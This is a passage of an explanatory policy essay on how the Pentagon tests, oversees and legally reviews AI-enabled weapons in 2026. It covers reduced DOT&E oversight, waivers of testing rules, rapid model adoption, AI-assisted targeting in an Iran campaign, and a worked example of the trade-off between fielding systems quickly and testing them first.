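Oversight is thinnest for weapons on the fast track, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements.

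DOD Manual 5000.101 also applies to AI-enabled systems on the fast track. But only programmes on the oversight list have to submit their operational test plans to DOT&E for approval, so the office has no formal chance to object if a plan for one of the other 95 or so of the 110 programmes contains 300 runs of 20 scenarios instead of 300 scenarios. The GAO figures don't show how many of the 110 contain AI.

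The public can also see less of the test results. In August 2026, members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees wrote to Hegseth that DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July, and asked why (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Outsiders could read the AIM-9X's test results in reports from that series. Without equivalent reports on AI-enabled weapons, outside statisticians can't check whether the tests support officials' claims.

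### Guidelines without enough staff

The Pentagon also has ethical guidelines for AI, which it calls Responsible AI. In 2022, it divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks. Its Chief Digital and AI Office provides guidance and tools, and the services and agencies are supposed to do most of the rest. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*.

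GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the AI office define who does what in the Responsible AI forum and how often the forum meets. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. The office in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials acknowledged that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

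These guidelines cover much more than testing, so a project can depart from them and still be well tested. But the vacancies are a poor sign, because somebody has to turn the Pentagon's principles in the guidelines, such as traceability, into specific requirements for each project.

The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. GAO reports that under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, it means using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns what a supplier may forbid, and removing usage restrictions does not make a model any more or less likely to mistake a lorry for a missile launcher.

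### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Department of War (2026) set out seven priority projects in its January strategy, including Agent Network. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release.

The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI (GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Kane and Chaudhry confirm that this includes testing requirements.

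The board can't waive the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapons before full-rate production. But many of the requirements that matter most for AI, such as the withheld dataset, come from department policy, which the board could presumably waive. A programme could then hold an operational test that satisfies the law but provides little evidence of how the system performs in unfamiliar conditions. The board's power to allow this isn't evidence that it has done so. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), which Senator Schiff introduced in June 2026, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by statute, so the board couldn't waive them.

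Whether 30 days is enough depends largely on what testers have prepared. To show 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, they need 299 independent scenarios without a failure. If they started from nothing when a model came out, they would have to write, run and score about ten scenarios a day. With 299 realistic scenarios already written and hidden from developers, and a reliable way to score them, they could run the whole set in a few days and spend the remaining weeks investigating failures and testing the model with its operators. They would also have to replace scenarios that leaked or became outdated.

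The testing workload grows with the number of suppliers. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match. If each of the eight companies released a new model every three months, testers would have to evaluate 32 models a year, or about one every 11 days.

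The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, reinforced this approach. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which includes making sure AI is reliable, robust and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't name an office to do this work or direct any funding to it, while it too requires agencies to deploy new models within about a month.

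### Targeting in the Iran campaign

The largest known use of these tools in combat was in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

This work combines two kinds of AI. Maven began in 2017 as a project to detect and identify objects in pictures and video. Developers usually train networks for this task on labelled examples, which puts it within the main scope of DOD Manual 5000.101. The manual excludes generative models such as Claude. Even if Maven's detectors had passed every test in the manual, the results would not show whether a language model ranked the detected objects sensibly.

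The campaign figures measure how much the system produced and how quickly. They don't include the share of proposed targets that were wrong or that analysts rejected, or the results of any test before the campaign. The number of strikes doesn't measure the system's accuracy either, because a bomb can land exactly on a building wrongly listed as a target, and a strike may succeed more because an analyst corrected the model's suggestion than because of the model itself.

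The figures also leave out how much human checking took place. If one team had checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had nearly half an hour. Testers would need to know roughly how long each check took, because analysts who catch most errors in half an hour may catch few in 86 seconds.

A mistaken strike in such a campaign could result from an old intelligence report, a hurried human check, a faulty weapon or the model. Investigators would need records from each stage to tell these causes apart, as with the drone that misidentified a fuel lorry as a launcher. Without such records, nobody has a sound basis for blaming the AI for a particular strike or crediting it with the campaign's results.

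### Can an unexplained weapon pass legal review?

Before using a new weapon, states that have joined the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, must determine under Article 36 whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined the protocol but conducts similar legal reviews under its own policy.

The most important legal test for an AI weapon is usually whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails this test if its users can't direct it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires. The treaty has no rule about how a weapon's software reaches its outputs.

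One view is therefore that demonstrated performance is enough. If a detector tells tanks from buses at least as reliably as a trained crew, commanders can direct the weapon at tanks, however the network works internally. Setting a stricter standard for the software than for the crew could even lead to more deaths, if it made a force reject a detector that makes fewer mistakes than the crew.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that lawful use requires more predictability than this. Since 2021, it has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A lawyer who has seen only test scores can't predict what a weapon will do in a street unlike any of the test scenes. The committee bases its proposed prohibition on the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, but a proposal for a new rule doesn't establish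 that current law prohibits such weapons.

Both views concern the weapon's effects, so they are more similar than they appear. A lawyer needs to know about the mechanism only to predict those effects in untested conditions. For example, the MSTAR radar classifier relied heavily on the ground around the vehicle. Its high benchmark score might support its use on similar ground, but would be very little help to a lawyer assessing its use in a town.

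The treaty's phrase "some or all circumstances" allows limited approval. Lawyers could approve a weapon with an unexplained classifier for a stretch of open sea that commanders had checked for civilian ships, and withhold approval for towns until they had better evidence. The law therefore seems to allow approval of an unexplained weapon, but a review that relies on performance alone can justify approval only for conditions close to those tested. If the forces replaced the model every month, lawyers would need new evidence every month that its effects had not changed.

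Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a weapons review at all. Even if it doesn't, commanders who act on its recommendations must still do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military one. Citing the software's average accuracy doesn't fulfil that duty, because an average doesn't show whether a particular building is a barracks.

American policy on autonomous weapons may soon change. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the Pentagon to update its main policy on them, which could have radical effects.

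### Is slow testing itself a risk?

Hegseth argues that delays in acquisition harm troops. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, as Military Times reports. On this view, soldiers face more danger while they wait for a weapon that is being bought cautiously. When he announced the barrier-removal team, Hegseth said that the department now treated barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also estimated that the DOT&E reorganisation would save $300 million a year.

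The argument is sound in principle, and it can justify fielding a weapon that might be faulty. Suppose a base faces 100 attack drones a month and its present defences stop 50. A new system should stop 80, but there is a one-in-five chance that it has a hidden fault and will stop only 20. On average it will stop 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 drones a month, so the base is better off using it untested than not using it.

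Suppose a month of testing would reveal the fault if it exists, and the base would keep its old defences if the test found the fault. After the test, the expected number stopped would be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 a month.

| Choice | First month | Each later month |
|---|---|---|
| Field the system without testing | 68 | 68 |
| Test for a month, then decide | 50 | 74 |
| Field the system and test it at the same time | 68 | 74 |

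Waiting for the test loses 18 drones in the first month and gains six in every later month, so it produces a net gain only if the system stays in use for more than four months. Fielding the system while testing it is better than waiting or fielding it without a test, but only if testers are available.

The calculation assumes that the fault would otherwise go unnoticed. In air defence it probably wouldn't, because the base would see the drones getting through. A targeting aid's mistakes are harder to see, since an analyst may never learn that a destroyed building was a school. The case for speed is therefore stronger for systems whose failures are quickly obvious and do limited harm, and weaker for those that help to choose what to attack. It also depends on who bears the risk, since soldiers may accept some danger from a new weapon that protects them, but civilians near its targets have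 no say.

People who want more testing capacity don't generally defend the old pace. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of barriers necessary and long overdue, but insufficient. They argue that hurried evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and then avoid using it. A former Trump administration official, quoted in the letter from Senator Warren's office, doubted that DOT&E could perform all its legal duties with "a couple of handfuls of people".

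A December 2025 GAO report offers evidence that testing can be faster without being weaker. It compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending, including the fast track, largely lacked these practices. When testers join late, they find faults after the design has become hard to change, and the time spent on repairs looks like a delay caused by testing.

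GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was that the Navy require continuing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in the spring of 2026. Several would bring testers into each programme from the start, which would require more testers at that stage, but the office that oversees their work has about a third of the posts it had in May 2025.
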